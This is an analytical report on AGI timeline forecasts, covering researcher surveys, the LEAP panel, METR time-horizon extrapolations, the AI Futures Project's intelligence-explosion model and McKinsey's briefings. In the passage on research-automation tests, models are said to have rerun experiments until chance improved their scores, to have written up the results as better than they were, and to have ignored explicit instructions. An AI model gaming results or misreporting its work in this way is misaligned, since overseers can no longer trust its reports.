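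In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, though no one has shown that either group knows something the other doesn't.

### Why the last job comes 69 years after the last task

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is not a product of the curve-fitting. It is there in the raw answers.

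| Question put to respondents | Median answer, HLMI (tasks) | Median answer, FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The survey software randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two questions, with 1,714 answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. A chance difference in how pessimistic the two groups were about AI can't explain a gap this large, especially one that appeared in three consecutive surveys.

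Only the HLMI group was told to assume no major disruption to science, but this can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts. For it to account for the difference between a 30% chance within 20 years and a 2% chance, respondents would have to believe there was about a 93% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent automation. Few people who chose to answer a survey about machine learning probably believed that.

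The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL group reached the question about all occupations, they had already thought of the job they considered hardest to automate and estimated a date for it. The HLMI group went straight to "every task" without such an example. Respondents may have read "every task" as "more or less everything", but "all occupations" as including even the hardest job.

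In a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the forecast dates for AI performing 90% of tasks and 99% of tasks were 25 years apart. This suggests that respondents who read "every" as "nearly every" could account for a good part of the gap, though more than forty years would remain unexplained.

Another possibility is that people judge AI differently when they think about jobs, because they know the difficulties of their own work better than those of winning a Nobel Prize. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap*. They did not ask about AGI, but 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. The drop may be reasonable, since making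 a brilliant discovery and being broadly competent at a job are different achievements. But it goes in the same direction as the gap between HLMI and FAOL, and it appears in two groups that otherwise agree on very little.

Grace and colleagues estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area had come toward human level since they joined it and extending that rate of progress into the future. The median projection was 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years researchers gave when asked directly about HLMI than to the 93 they gave for FAOL. But it supports the earlier date less strongly than it seems to, because each projection covers only one area and AGI would need all of them.

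Adamczewski treats the two questions as two wordings of the same question and combines the answers with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073. A combined date keeps writers from choosing between 2047 and 2116 according to taste, but it merges two answers without finding out which one people meant, or whether they meant either. Of the 20 articles citing the survey that he checked, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and none gave only the FAOL date.

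### Later surveys, and one that has no date in it

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts kept moving earlier after 2023. These researchers also answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026, which Todd says was faster than AI experts expected.

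In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people that sceptics have quoted ever since. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is an opinion about a method, so it can't be turned into a date. A researcher could reject scaling and still expect AGI within five years, because they think somebody will find a better method. Another could believe that scaling will work but expect it to take until 2060 to build enough power stations. The figure contradicts a short timeline only if the forecast relies on scaling alone. It is also getting harder to interpret, because developers keep adding new kinds of training and it is no longer obvious what would count as the "current" approaches of 2025.

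Forecasters on the site Metaculus give much earlier dates than any of the researcher surveys. At the end of 2024 they put the chance of the first general AI system at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median was about fifty years away. Users can change their forecasts at any time, so the forecasts can reflect news sooner than a survey can. But users also choose which questions to answer, and a question about general AI attracts people who already think about it a lot. Walsh's complaint about the AGI researchers of 2012 applies to these forecasters too.

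### A panel, and an argument about 23%

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is meant to match the speed of a forecasting site without letting participants select themselves. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks the panel's experts new questions. It also asks the same questions of members of the public and of superforecasters, who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments.

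In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. It can write a decent short story, but its novels still need heavy rewriting. The rapid scenario matches some predictions AI company leaders were making. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, according to the launch report.

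The survey asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely that scenario was. A reader pointed this out in the comments under the launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the blogger titotal later analysed the mistake at length in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. The Institute corrected both the report and the post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario.

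Two experts could both answer 23% and still disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. One might be certain that progress will be moderate, giving the rapid scenario no chance, but expect 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that every panelist will pick "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to pick it.

Most people would be somewhere in between. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of the panel will say progress is rapid if it is, and that 10% will say so even if it isn't. An answer of 23% then implies a 19% chance of rapid progress, since 0.19 × 80% plus 0.81 × 10% comes to about 23%. If the expert instead expects those shares to be 60% and 5%, the same answer implies a 33% chance. The figure in the original sentence could therefore have been too high or too low, and readers can't tell which from the published average.

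The Institute had a good reason for asking such an odd question. No instrument measures whether AI progress has been "rapid", so somebody has to judge, and naming the judges in advance lets the Institute score the forecasts in 2030. The problem was reporting a prediction of the judges' votes as a prediction about the world. The phrase "most closely mirrors" weakens that reading further, because a panelist can choose the rapid scenario as the nearest option even when half of its details haven't happened. The simpler version had already spread by December 2025, when Wladawsky-Berger repeated it as "only a 23% chance".

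An average also hides how divided the panel is. In the same wave, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The most confident quarter put it at 81% and the least confident quarter at 30%. The top quarter also expected AI-discovered drugs to account for half of US sales of newly approved medicines in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected a tenth.

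### 80% before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it happens

The panel's clearest result on AGI comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its AGI question also relies on the panelists' own judgement, but it avoids the earlier confusion. It has a yes-or-no outcome, whether most of the panel comes to agree that AGI exists, so the answers are ordinary probabilities. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen, superforecasters expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

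Multiplying the experts' two answers, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625). Because 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, drawing a straight line between those two points on the conditional curve gives a date of 2057 or 2058.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
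| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057–58 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047. If their curve has the same shape as the experts' but runs three years earlier, it reaches 50% in about 2054 or 2055.

The overall midpoint is sensitive to the first answer. With the conditional dates unchanged, it would be 2053 if the chance of AGI before 2100 were 90%, and 2063 if it were 70%. The remaining 20% covers futures in which AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives but the panel can't agree that it has.

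Multiplying two group medians like this doesn't always give the median of the members' overall chances. For example, on a panel of three, the first member might give a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. The second says 80% and 90%, and the third 40% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, as on the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the members' overall chances for 2050 are 19%, 72% and 20%, so the median is 20%. This example uses numbers chosen to produce a mismatch. If the people who think AGI is most likely also expect it soonest, the same person gives the median answer to both questions and the multiplication is exact. That pattern seems more likely, so 40% is probably not far off, but we would need the individual answers to confirm it.

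The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, but neither confirms the other because the two groups were forecasting different things. The superforecasters' date is for a commercial product that does desk work, and it assumes that AGI comes this century. The 2023 survey's date is for machines that can do everything, and it allows for the possibility that HLMI never comes. LEAP's threshold is easier to meet, and its panel knew about two and a half more years of progress, so the panel was if anything the more cautious group.

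They have since moved in the other direction, at least about how much AI will matter. Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8, and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, is at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In Wave 8 the experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above by 2040, far more than the 20% or so that their other answers imply for AGI by 2039. Evidently some of them think AI could change society as much as farming did before most of the panel would call it AGI, so on the panel's own view the AGI date is too late an estimate of when AI will start to matter.

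The near-term forecasts in the same wave give some reason to think the panel still underestimated the pace of progress. Panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and three days before it closed, the testing organisation METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase the experts had expected by the end of the year.

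## What forecasts from trends and models show

Some forecasts of when AGI will arrive measure how quickly AI is improving and extend the trend, rather than collecting opinions through surveys and panels. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes this use of the measure, but notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

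### From a doubling time to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, one formula gives the wait for any target:

months to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between today's horizon and the target. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The table starts from 27 hours and shows the wait at both this rate and METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months.

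| Target | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 3.6 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months | 81 months |

The choice of target has a modest effect on the forecast. At the faster rate, AI reaches career-long tasks only 19 months after year-long ones, and even at the slower rate it reaches career-long tasks in 2033. The doubling time would have to average about 26 months for AI to take until mid-2040 to reach tasks that last a work-year. Anyone who expects AGI in 2040 must therefore think that the trend will slow sharply or that the horizon measures the wrong thing.

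The doubling time matters more, and it depends on the year the trend is measured from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks used, since METR's previous set gave 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, and used that rate to estimate a median of three years to AGI. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the ones that work. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the computing budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget does. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

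Errors in the horizon itself affect forecasts less. METR's January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate. Estimates for a single model can be much less certain. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends of that interval are 13 months apart at the current rate.

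A steady doubling in time horizons doesn't have to mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 easier to achieve. Later growth has not had this advantage, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, already had a horizon of an hour. The increase from one hour to 27 is 4.8 doublings in about 20 months, or about one every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

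### Why no horizon is known to equal AGI

The formula needs a target horizon, and nobody has shown that any particular horizon amounts to AGI. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, whereas LEAP's threshold covers every desk occupation. An employer wouldn't consider a model with a 50% success rate able to do the job. A year of real work also involves more than one long exercise with a marking scheme, because a worker gets to know the organisation, discovers halfway through that the original aim was wrong, and changes it. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks might be able to do all of this or none of it.

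The biggest doubt is about work that a computer can't mark. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because answers are easy to check, and warned that it may be less general than it looks. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, however.

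In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. He compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the two companies. For 1 September 2026, an extrapolation from general test scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

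Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% is well above METR's own result for public models, up to 27 hours at 50%. Critics also told Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some real tasks are impossible. If more than one request in five is impossible, no model can reach 80% success on tasks of any length.

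A constant gap of a factor of 133 would only postpone the date by about seven doublings, or 25 months at the current rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. If that continues, the trend in test results can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but it measures what forecasters want to know about.

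### The AI Futures Project's model and its revisions

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project built its three-stage model around that feedback loop. The first stage, in which AI automates coding, ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need.

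In the second stage, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. This stage ends when AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third stage, the automated researchers build better successors, and the model estimates how quickly this leads to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything (called TED-AI) and then to superintelligence. Throughout, faster research speeds up further progress.

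The team behind *AI 2027* has changed its dates several times. The scenario, published in April 2025, described the path the team thought most likely rather than its median forecast, and some of the forecasters involved did not expect superhuman AI as early as 2027. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast behind the scenario, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

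The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on 31 December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Four weeks later, the project published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. For example, a reader who thought the old median was 2027 would overstate how far the forecasters' own estimates had moved.

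The August 2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team, gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all of the team's forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The forecasts have moved in both directions, though readers tend to expect one revision to be followed by another in the same direction.

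### The report that moved everyone

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

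Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is four fifths of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4, so the figure that moved the forecasts is quite uncertain. Lifland and colleagues say that a factor of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure.

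Lifland and colleagues' own model had not predicted this. In August, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. Results with a 1-in-25 chance sometimes happen even when a model is good, and the true speed-up may be smaller than 1.7. Lifland and colleagues nonetheless accept that the model was wrong, and say they could not reach strong conclusions about why. They also used several other methods alongside the model.

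| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027, if the loop takes off |
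| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that reach a 1.7 speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these six methods start from METR's estimate or from what researchers and Anthropic report about their own work, so one error could move several dates together. The last method needs particular care because it relies on runs that the team had thought improbable in August. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues got later dates when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

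The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but Lifland and colleagues don't estimate how likely a slowdown is. They are campaigning for one, so their forecast is what they expect if companies and governments ignore their advice. Suppose the chance of SAR in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that delays SAR past 2027 is 20%. The overall chance is then 48%, which is too low to call "likely". The post's full title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the assumption.

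Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives an even earlier date from METR's report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The main disagreement with people who have much longer timelines is over whether it will compound.

### Why full automation might take until 2040

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, used to expect full automation even later than his current median of 2040. In April 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), and its description gave their timelines as 2045 or later. They argued then that AI would need more hardware and many complementary innovations, not just better software, before it could transform the economy.

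Erdil's main doubt is about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed stock of computer chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. This requires each improvement in AI to make the next one easier to reach, and the loop to run through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the condition as r, the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

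A small difference in r has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling after full automation of research takes three months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, and ten doublings take about 19 months. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, and ten take more than 13 years. Two people who agree that AI will take over AI research in 2027 could still give dates for superintelligence that are more than a decade apart.

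Experiments may also slow research, since AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas and time to train new systems. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project, the project could go only five times faster even if AI did everything else instantly. Other parts of the work are changing quickly. OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 agent-workdays of effort from AI for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which points out that the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* also says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

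METR's report is evidence against part of this argument. If waiting took up more than half of research time, no amount of AI labour could double the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks the report rules out the strongest bottleneck views he had heard from economists. He still finds it plausible that computing power will run short a little later, and adds that some better algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs. The report strongly shortened his timeline to automated AI research, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an intelligence explosion will follow. On data, Kokotajlo replies that AI's need for so much of it is one of the limitations that will "melt away" once automated research speeds up. That reply depends on the feedback loop being strong, which Erdil doubts.

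### When models try to do the research alone

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested directly whether AI can come up with a new idea in AI research. Epoch gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a technique for the later stages of training a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, it used a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

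Neither model invented anything comparable to the human technique. Sol achieved 35% of that technique's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put it at 15% after adjusting for that, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data did better but still fell short of its result, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

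Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got a similar result. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team adds that the agents ignored explicit instructions, including limits on the paper's length. Epoch AI has also tested six models on its own office work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

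These results are compatible with METR's. An assistant that writes the code and runs the experiments can double a team's speed even if it never has a good idea, but SAR requires AI to replace the team. The tests are therefore evidence against the claim that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September, at least for public models. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because Epoch tested only one invention, Anthropic's internal models may be better than its public ones, and Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast".

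### Slow diffusion

Other sceptics think AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities grow quickly. In a 2025 debate with Kokotajlo, the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan argued that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly, according to Limitless Podcast's summary. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity. Better test scores don't by themselves shorten the time companies need to reorganise their work around a new technology, regulators need to approve it, or people need to learn to trust it.

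This argument is strongest for thresholds that depend on use, such as a measurable effect on productivity. It gives little reason to expect AGI itself to arrive later. It also applies less to AI research than to hospitals or courts, because AI companies can use their own models as soon as they have them, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff do. Past rates of adoption are the best available guide to what comes next unless that research leads to AI far beyond human experts, in which case they might be a poor one.

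In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and doesn't see the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models can't take over all white-collar work, and says he has argued for a year and a half that their limited ability to learn holds them back. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he expects AI research to remove those limits.

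### What Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI "more competent than any human expert before 2029". Patel puts Kokotajlo's estimate above 50% and Erdil's at around 20%, and reports that both men did not consider the difference huge.

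That gap is much smaller than their headline dates suggest. Patel also writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year" while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. These dates are 13 years apart, but they refer to different events, and Kokotajlo's has no probability attached. Erdil's 2040 median is compatible with a one in five chance of something extraordinary within about two years.

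The summary also makes the two men's forecasts sound more definite. At the start of the conversation, Erdil gave "maybe" 10–20% for a software-only singularity over the next three years, or by late 2029. Patel's version uses the top of that range and ends the period eleven months earlier. Kokotajlo said that the full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", and might come in 2028 or 2029. He thought a large acceleration would probably follow, though he was less certain of that, and his whole forecast assumed that AI companies would not slow down substantially.

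Both men think AI is improving quickly, and both take the possibility of an explosion seriously enough to want a plan for it. They disagree about whether the feedback loop will stay strong when computing power and data don't grow with it. Evidence from Anthropic can show that AI speeds up research today, but not how long the loop would run without people in it.

What happens by the end of 2028 won't settle the argument either. By Patel's figures, an explosion by then is about 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's view as on Erdil's (50% ÷ 20%), and no explosion is 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's (80% ÷ 50%), so neither result would show that one of them had been foolish. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If 2027 brought those things but no automated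 researcher, that would fit Erdil's forecast well, but Kokotajlo's forecast also makes that outcome only slightly less likely than not.

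## What consultancies and policy reports tell their readers

Many executives and officials get AGI forecasts second-hand, from a consultancy's briefing or a policy report. These documents usually give advice, so the dates in them can influence what a company builds or what a government prepares for. McKinsey, one of the largest management consultancies, has published two briefings on AGI. It reported other people's forecasts with their hedges in the first, but four years later, in the second, it made its own claim without hedging.

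### McKinsey in 2020

Federico Berruti, Pieter Nel and Rob Whiteman wrote McKinsey's *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* in April 2020 for business leaders who had seen alarming headlines about AI. They reported that "many of the most respected researchers and academics" thought AGI was decades away, and that some did not expect it this century, giving Brooks's date of 2300 as their first example. They added that Hinton and Hassabis considered AGI nowhere close, and quoted LeCun's complaint that AGI "is not a 'thing'".

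But they also wrote that many academics saw at least a chance of human-level AI within ten years. They quoted a 2017 talk by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, who gave a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it never happens, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives after 2040.

Sutton's is the only AGI forecast in either briefing with both dates and probabilities. In 2020 he gave AGI a one in four chance within ten years and an even chance within twenty, so people who think AGI is years away and people who think it is decades away could both cite his forecast.

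Berruti and colleagues concluded that "even a small probability" of AGI in the next decade was a reason to pay attention, because AGI could change society so much. That argument holds even for probabilities much lower than Sutton's 25%. Their checklist for executives began with following the field closely, especially for signs that AGI was advancing faster than expected. This was a fair summary of the evidence in 2020, when the main survey of AI researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025 and 50% by 2061.

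### How a reported belief became McKinsey's own claim

McKinsey's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (March 2024) reuses much of this material, from the list of abilities that AI lacks to the newborn fawn that can stand without lessons. It leaves out Sutton's forecast, the researchers who saw a chance of AGI within ten years, and the argument that a small chance justifies attention. It also leaves out Hinton, so readers don't learn that he, one of the sceptics from 2020, cut his estimate to 5 to 20 years in 2023. Brooks is the only person it still cites for a date.

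| Text | When AGI will arrive | Whose view | Chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2020 | "Decades away"; for some, not this century | "Many of the most respected researchers and academics" | 25% by 2030 (Sutton) |
| McKinsey, 2024, main text | "Decades away"; for a few, not this century "(or ever)" | "Most researchers and academics" | Not given |
| McKinsey, 2024, summary | "Decades, if not centuries" | "Many researchers" | Not given |
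| McKinsey, 2024, advice | "Still decades away, at the very least" | McKinsey's own | Not given |

The first change was from "many of the most respected" researchers to "most" researchers. The 2020 wording refers only to some eminent researchers, while "most" is a claim about the majority of the field and needs a survey to support it. All six articles in the 2024 reference list are McKinsey's own, and none is a survey of AI researchers.

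McKinsey then merged two groups in its summary. In the main text, most researchers expect AGI in decades and "a few" expect it after 2100 or never. In the summary, "many researchers" hold one belief that covers both. The word "centuries" also goes further than the main text supports. The year 2105, for example, is in the next century but was only 81 years away in 2024. Of the forecasts McKinsey reported, only Brooks's 2300 was centuries away.

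The claim changes for the last time under the heading about what executives can do, where McKinsey wrote that "AGI is still decades away, at the very least." This version doesn't mention researchers or use the word "believe", and it turns the date that most researchers supposedly considered likely into the earliest possible one. A few pages earlier, McKinsey had called the timing of AGI "uncertain". An executive who turns straight to the advice sees the most confident version of the claim.

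Some of the advice changed to match. In 2020 McKinsey suggested small investments in the parts of a business most exposed to "AGI developments", and in 2024 it suggested them for parts exposed to "AI developments". McKinsey also dropped its reminder that AGI might advance faster than expected. Each of these edits could be ordinary shortening, and the result may not have been intended.

### Testing the 2024 wording against the survey

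The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was already available when McKinsey's explainer came out, and each of the explainer's phrases can be checked against it for both of the survey's thresholds. In the table, "decades, at the very least" means at least two decades after March 2024, and "centuries" means more than one century after that date.

| McKinsey's wording | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
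|---|---|---|
| "Decades" | 50% by 2047 | 50% by 2116 |
| "If not centuries" | Less than a 20% chance of arrival after 2124 or never | Just under a 50% chance of arrival after 2124 or never |
| "At the very least" | About a 44% chance of arrival before this minimum | About a 14% chance of arrival before this minimum |
| No mention of an early chance | 10% by 2027 | 10% by 2037 |

The 44% and 14% come from drawing straight lines between the survey's published points, so they are approximate.

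"Decades" fits the median forecast for HLMI well. "Most researchers" is borderline, since the median respondent who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within exactly 20 years. "Centuries" describes only the tail of the forecast. The main problem is "at the very least", because the surveyed researchers gave HLMI a more than 40% chance of arriving within the period that McKinsey excluded.

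McKinsey may have meant something closer to FAOL. Its explainer defines AGI as AI with capabilities that "rival those of a human" and lists fine motor skills and empathy among those still missing. "Decades, if not centuries" is an excellent summary for FAOL, but a 14% chance that it will arrive sooner than that phrase implies is still too high to ignore. Readers of the explainer also can't tell which threshold McKinsey meant.

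McKinsey became more certain that AGI was distant while researchers' forecasts were moving earlier. It dropped Sutton's 2017 forecast just as other researchers' estimates were approaching it. By 2023 the survey's curve gave a 20% chance by 2031, which was not far from his forecast.

### Two years later

The explainer was still on McKinsey's German careers site on 28 August 2026, with the phrase "decades away, at the very least" unchanged. Some readers there were presumably choosing a career, so a claim about the next twenty years could matter more to them than to most executives.

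Within two weeks, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, had said of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the same model, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. McKinsey and Huang differ by at least two decades on when AGI arrives, and neither sets a threshold precise enough to settle who is wrong.

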